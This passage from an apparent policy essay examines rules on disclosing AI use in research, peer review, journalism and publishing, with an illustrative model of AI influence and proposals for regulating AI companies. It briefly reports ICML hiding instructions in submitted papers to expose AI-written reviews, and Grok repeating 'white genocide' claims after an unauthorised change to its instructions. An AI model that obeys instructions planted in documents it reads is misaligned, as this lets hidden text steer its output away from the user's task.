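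However, ICLR recommends, but does not require, that researchers disclose using AI to brainstorm or find research topics, which is hard to separate from using it to propose a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot what people have overlooked about car-free town centres. It mentions that delivery vans may move to the side streets, and she decides to test this. She could describe the help as finding a topic or as proposing a hypothesis, and she would have to disclose it only if she chose the second description.

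Such statements also tend to be general. In their paper on IdeaLens, Rajendhran and colleagues use much the same categories as ICLR. They report that coding agents gave feedback on their methods many times, and list brainstorming among their other uses of AI. Readers can't tell from this which ideas, if any, came from AI.

The publisher Springer Nature instead sorts AI uses by risk. Under *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), low-risk uses add no "new intellectual content", while uses that may influence "interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement" require disclosure and human oversight. Authors may not present AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions "as human-derived".

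This rule comes closest to covering influence on thinking, but its examples are hard to apply. Under it, comparing methods with an AI is low-risk, while asking the AI to suggest methods needs more caution. "Stress-testing research questions" is also low-risk, even though a good objection from a chatbot could change the whole study. An author who has forgotten that her hypothesis came from an AI will break the last rule without knowing it.

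Conferences have made even more specific rules for peer reviewers. The *LLM Policy* of ICML, another major machine learning conference, lets some reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their review. They may not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or ask it for key points or an outline, even if they write every word of the review themselves.

The organisers' known method of enforcement nevertheless depended on the wording of reviews. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out so that a review written by AI would contain telltale signs. In March 2026, Library Learning Space (2026) reported that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the AI rules when reviewing other papers. A reviewer who asked a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then described them in her own words would probably not have been caught.

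ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* takes a better approach for 2027. It requires reviewers who generate or edit any part of a review with AI to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the AI. Comparing the original assessment with the final review would show what changed after the AI became involved. But a reviewer could still consult a chatbot before writing the "original" assessment, and the requirement seems to apply only if AI text or edits end up in the review.

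### How often people disclose AI use

Most people who should disclose AI use apparently don't. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu reported in 2025 that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had adopted AI policies. Of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed any AI use. If just one in ten of those papers involved AI, about 1% of that group disclosed it. Some authors didn't have to, since many journals don't require disclosure of language polishing.

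Newspapers also rarely tell readers when they use AI. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from American newspapers, and it flagged about 9% as at least partly AI-generated. Of the 100 flagged articles they read, only five disclosed AI use.

There is no comparable count for books. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, Friedman guessed that a quarter to half of their new books, especially nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She calls this a hunch, and the few presses she talked to may not be typical.

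Writers also have a reason not to disclose AI use. In 13 experiments Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, people who disclosed it lost trust. An author who admits using AI may therefore do worse than one who hides it, unless the hidden use is discovered.

These figures concern prose, where a detector can at least expose an omission. People might be more willing to admit to brainstorming with a chatbot than to letting it write for them, because fewer readers would object, but they are also less likely to remember it accurately. No study has measured which effect is larger.

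### Do these rules miss the main channel?

Rules about text seem to be aimed at the wrong thing if people mostly take ideas from chatbots rather than text. A 2023 Authors Guild survey offers some evidence that professional writers do this. Of the writers who used generative AI, 29% had brainstormed plots or characters with it, and about 7% had used it to generate their text, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Contract Clause Changes to Account for AI*. But the survey is old, and writers may have been reluctant to admit to generating text with AI.

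Counting writers isn't enough, because a single AI-written article can influence thousands of readers. A fair comparison has to include everyone whom AI reaches, either through text it wrote or through conversation. For each of these channels:

remaining influence = people reached × average effect on each − influence the rule prevents

In this example, with invented figures, a town has 10,000 adults. The effect is how many points AI moves a person's support for closing the centre, on a scale from 0 to 10. A new rule requires labels on AI-written articles. Publishers label half of them, and a label halves an article's effect.

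| | Reading AI-written text | Consulting a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Average effect on each | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total influence | 600 | 1,200 |
| Prevented by the rule | 150 | 0 |
| Remaining | 450 | 1,200 |

With these numbers the criticism is correct. Two thirds of the influence comes through chatbots, and the rule prevents only 8% of the total.

Reading becomes the larger channel if its effect exceeds 0.2 points per reader, the level at which the two channels are equal. At 0.3 points, perhaps because AI-written posts fill the town's online groups for months, reading contributes 1,800 of the 3,000 total points. The rule would then prevent 450 points, or 15% of the total. A labelling rule can therefore target the main channel and still leave most of the influence in place.

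The answer can also reverse if we subtract the effect of the web search that the chatbot replaced. If the search would have produced 0.4 of the 0.6 points, the chatbot's total falls to 400, less than the 600 from reading. But an AI-written article may also have replaced a journalist's article that would have moved readers just as much, so the same subtraction should apply to both totals.

Researchers know some of these quantities much better than others. Surveys show roughly how many people consult chatbots. Detectors show how much new web text AI wrote, but not how many people read it. A few experiments have measured how an ordinary assistant affects opinions. The effect of ordinary AI-written articles is less certain, because most experiments with written messages used models told to persuade.

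The effect of a label could be close to zero. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the label, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the message changed their views. If that holds for news articles, the rule in the example prevents nothing in either column. Labels might still help people choose what to read, but this experiment couldn't test that because it assigned the text.

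Extending the rule to ideas would have little effect on the second column. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 people who consult a chatbot write to the newspaper about the closure. A perfect rule about ideas would apply to those 50, who account for 30 of the 1,200 points. The other 1,950 people may vote differently or argue with their neighbours, but they have written nothing to label. Labelling the 50 letters wouldn't change their writers' minds back either.

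It might matter more to their readers. If a columnist with 5,000 readers takes her argument from a chatbot and writes it up herself, the argument reaches all of them in her own words. Neither the table nor the labelling laws cover this route.

The sum also ignores the direction of the shifts, and it omits framing and collective diversity.

### What the rules are for

Most of these rules exist to prevent deception, assign credit or settle ownership, and few were meant to limit influence on thinking. It is therefore fairer to judge a rule by whether it fails at its own purpose when someone takes ideas from an AI and writes the text herself than by how well it limits that influence, as the discussion above does.

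| Rule | Main purpose | Does it fail in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored mark | Telling readers that a person wrote the book | Partly, if readers also care who invented the plot |
| American copyright | Deciding who owns the expression | No, because nobody owns an idea |
| EU labels | Preventing deception by AI-generated content | Mostly not, because a person wrote the text and answers for it |
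| ICLR and Springer Nature policies | Credit and accountability for research | Yes, if the author doesn't disclose a hypothesis that came from AI |

Labels on prose can be useful for reasons that have little to do with anyone's thinking. Suppose the council receives 300 letters against the closure, all written by AI on behalf of one shopkeeper. The council needs to know that they don't come from 300 residents, whether or not the shopkeeper thought of the arguments himself.

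Generated text also influences its readers, and it's easy to produce in large amounts. A rule that modestly reduced that influence could be worth having even if a larger influence remained elsewhere. Seat belt laws are worthwhile even though they don't prevent most kinds of accidental death. The objection to labels is therefore stronger when evidence shows that they don't work than when it only shows that they don't cover everything.

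Enforcing a rule about ideas would require accused writers to open their private chat histories, because an idea detector's score isn't proof. A writer who had never used a chatbot would have nothing to show. In October 2026, the Guild wrote in *AI Best Practices for Publishers* that many authors already feared false accusations under the existing rules, and that publishers had cancelled several books for apparently containing AI text.

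People who expect someone to inspect their questions may stop asking them. In 2016 Jonathon Penney showed that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in June 2013. A resident who is unsure about immigration or her own health may learn a lot from a chatbot, and having to say where every idea came from would discourage her from using one. We also do not normally make writers list the friends, teachers and books that shaped an argument.

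These dangers grow with the rule-maker's power. A conference can reasonably ask reviewers for their AI exchanges about one paper, because reviewing is a limited job they agreed to do. Private contracts can cover ideas too. Mediabistro describes guidelines under which ghostwriters should tell clients if they used a chatbot to plan a chapter. A law requiring the same disclosure from every citizen with an opinion would be much harder to defend.

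### Rules for AI companies instead of writers

Governments and companies can also address influence at its source, without deciding who wrote a text. Each of the main proposals has some supporting evidence, but no trial has measured whether any of them makes people's views or ideas change less.

**Testing models for slant.** After their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues called for closer monitoring of the opinions built into AI writing tools. Companies have since published tests for political bias. Anthropic's November 2025 test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps equally well with both requests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own test that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias.

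Those companies chose the questions and the definition of bias, so outside testers should repeat the work. The tests should also resemble real use, since a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits people's posts. A wrong result might be unfair to a company, but it wouldn't lead anyone to accuse a writer of cheating. We still lack evidence on whether models that do well on such tests shift their users' opinions less.

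**Publishing the instructions.** The autocomplete experiments relied on hidden instructions, and a company could do the same. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps. xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions.

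Publishing the instructions makes this kind of tampering easier to spot, if someone checks that the published instructions are the ones in use. It can't reveal a slant that comes from training, which is probably more common in ordinary assistants. Many businesses also add their own instructions to a model they rent.

**Monitoring the diversity of ideas.** "Artificial Hivemind", by Jiang and colleagues, provides 26,000 open-ended questions for measuring how varied models' answers are. A company could run such a test before each release. Researchers would need regular samples of human writing on the same questions, such as letters to councils or admissions essays, to find out whether people's ideas are converging. Somebody would have to read those texts with the names removed and without deciding who or what wrote each one. In the earlier model of residents' letters, similarity hardly rose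 until most people used the same chatbot, so monitoring would have to begin before the problem was obvious.

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one for each member. This suggests keeping several chatbots in competition, though the evidence that more providers would help is mixed. A second assistant seemed to preserve variety in one experiment, but the models that Hewitt, Tsirtsis and their colleagues tested mostly pushed opinions in the same direction, and more chatbots like these would add little variety.

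**Access to usage data.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to chatbots, because most of what is known about their use is published by the companies that make them. Researchers could submit an analysis and receive only the totals, so nobody outside the company would need to read private chats.

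Experience with social media is a reason to put this access into law. Meta worked with academics on large experiments during the 2020 American election, and the results appeared in leading journals. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the researchers depended on Meta to provide data and to tell them what data existed.

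Usage data would show only how many people ask about a question and what the chatbot tells them. To measure influence, researchers would also need permission to run experiments with consenting users. For example, they could randomly vary which arguments a chatbot mentions first and survey the users weeks later. Such experiments would replace the invented figure in the town example with a measured average effect of consulting a chatbot.
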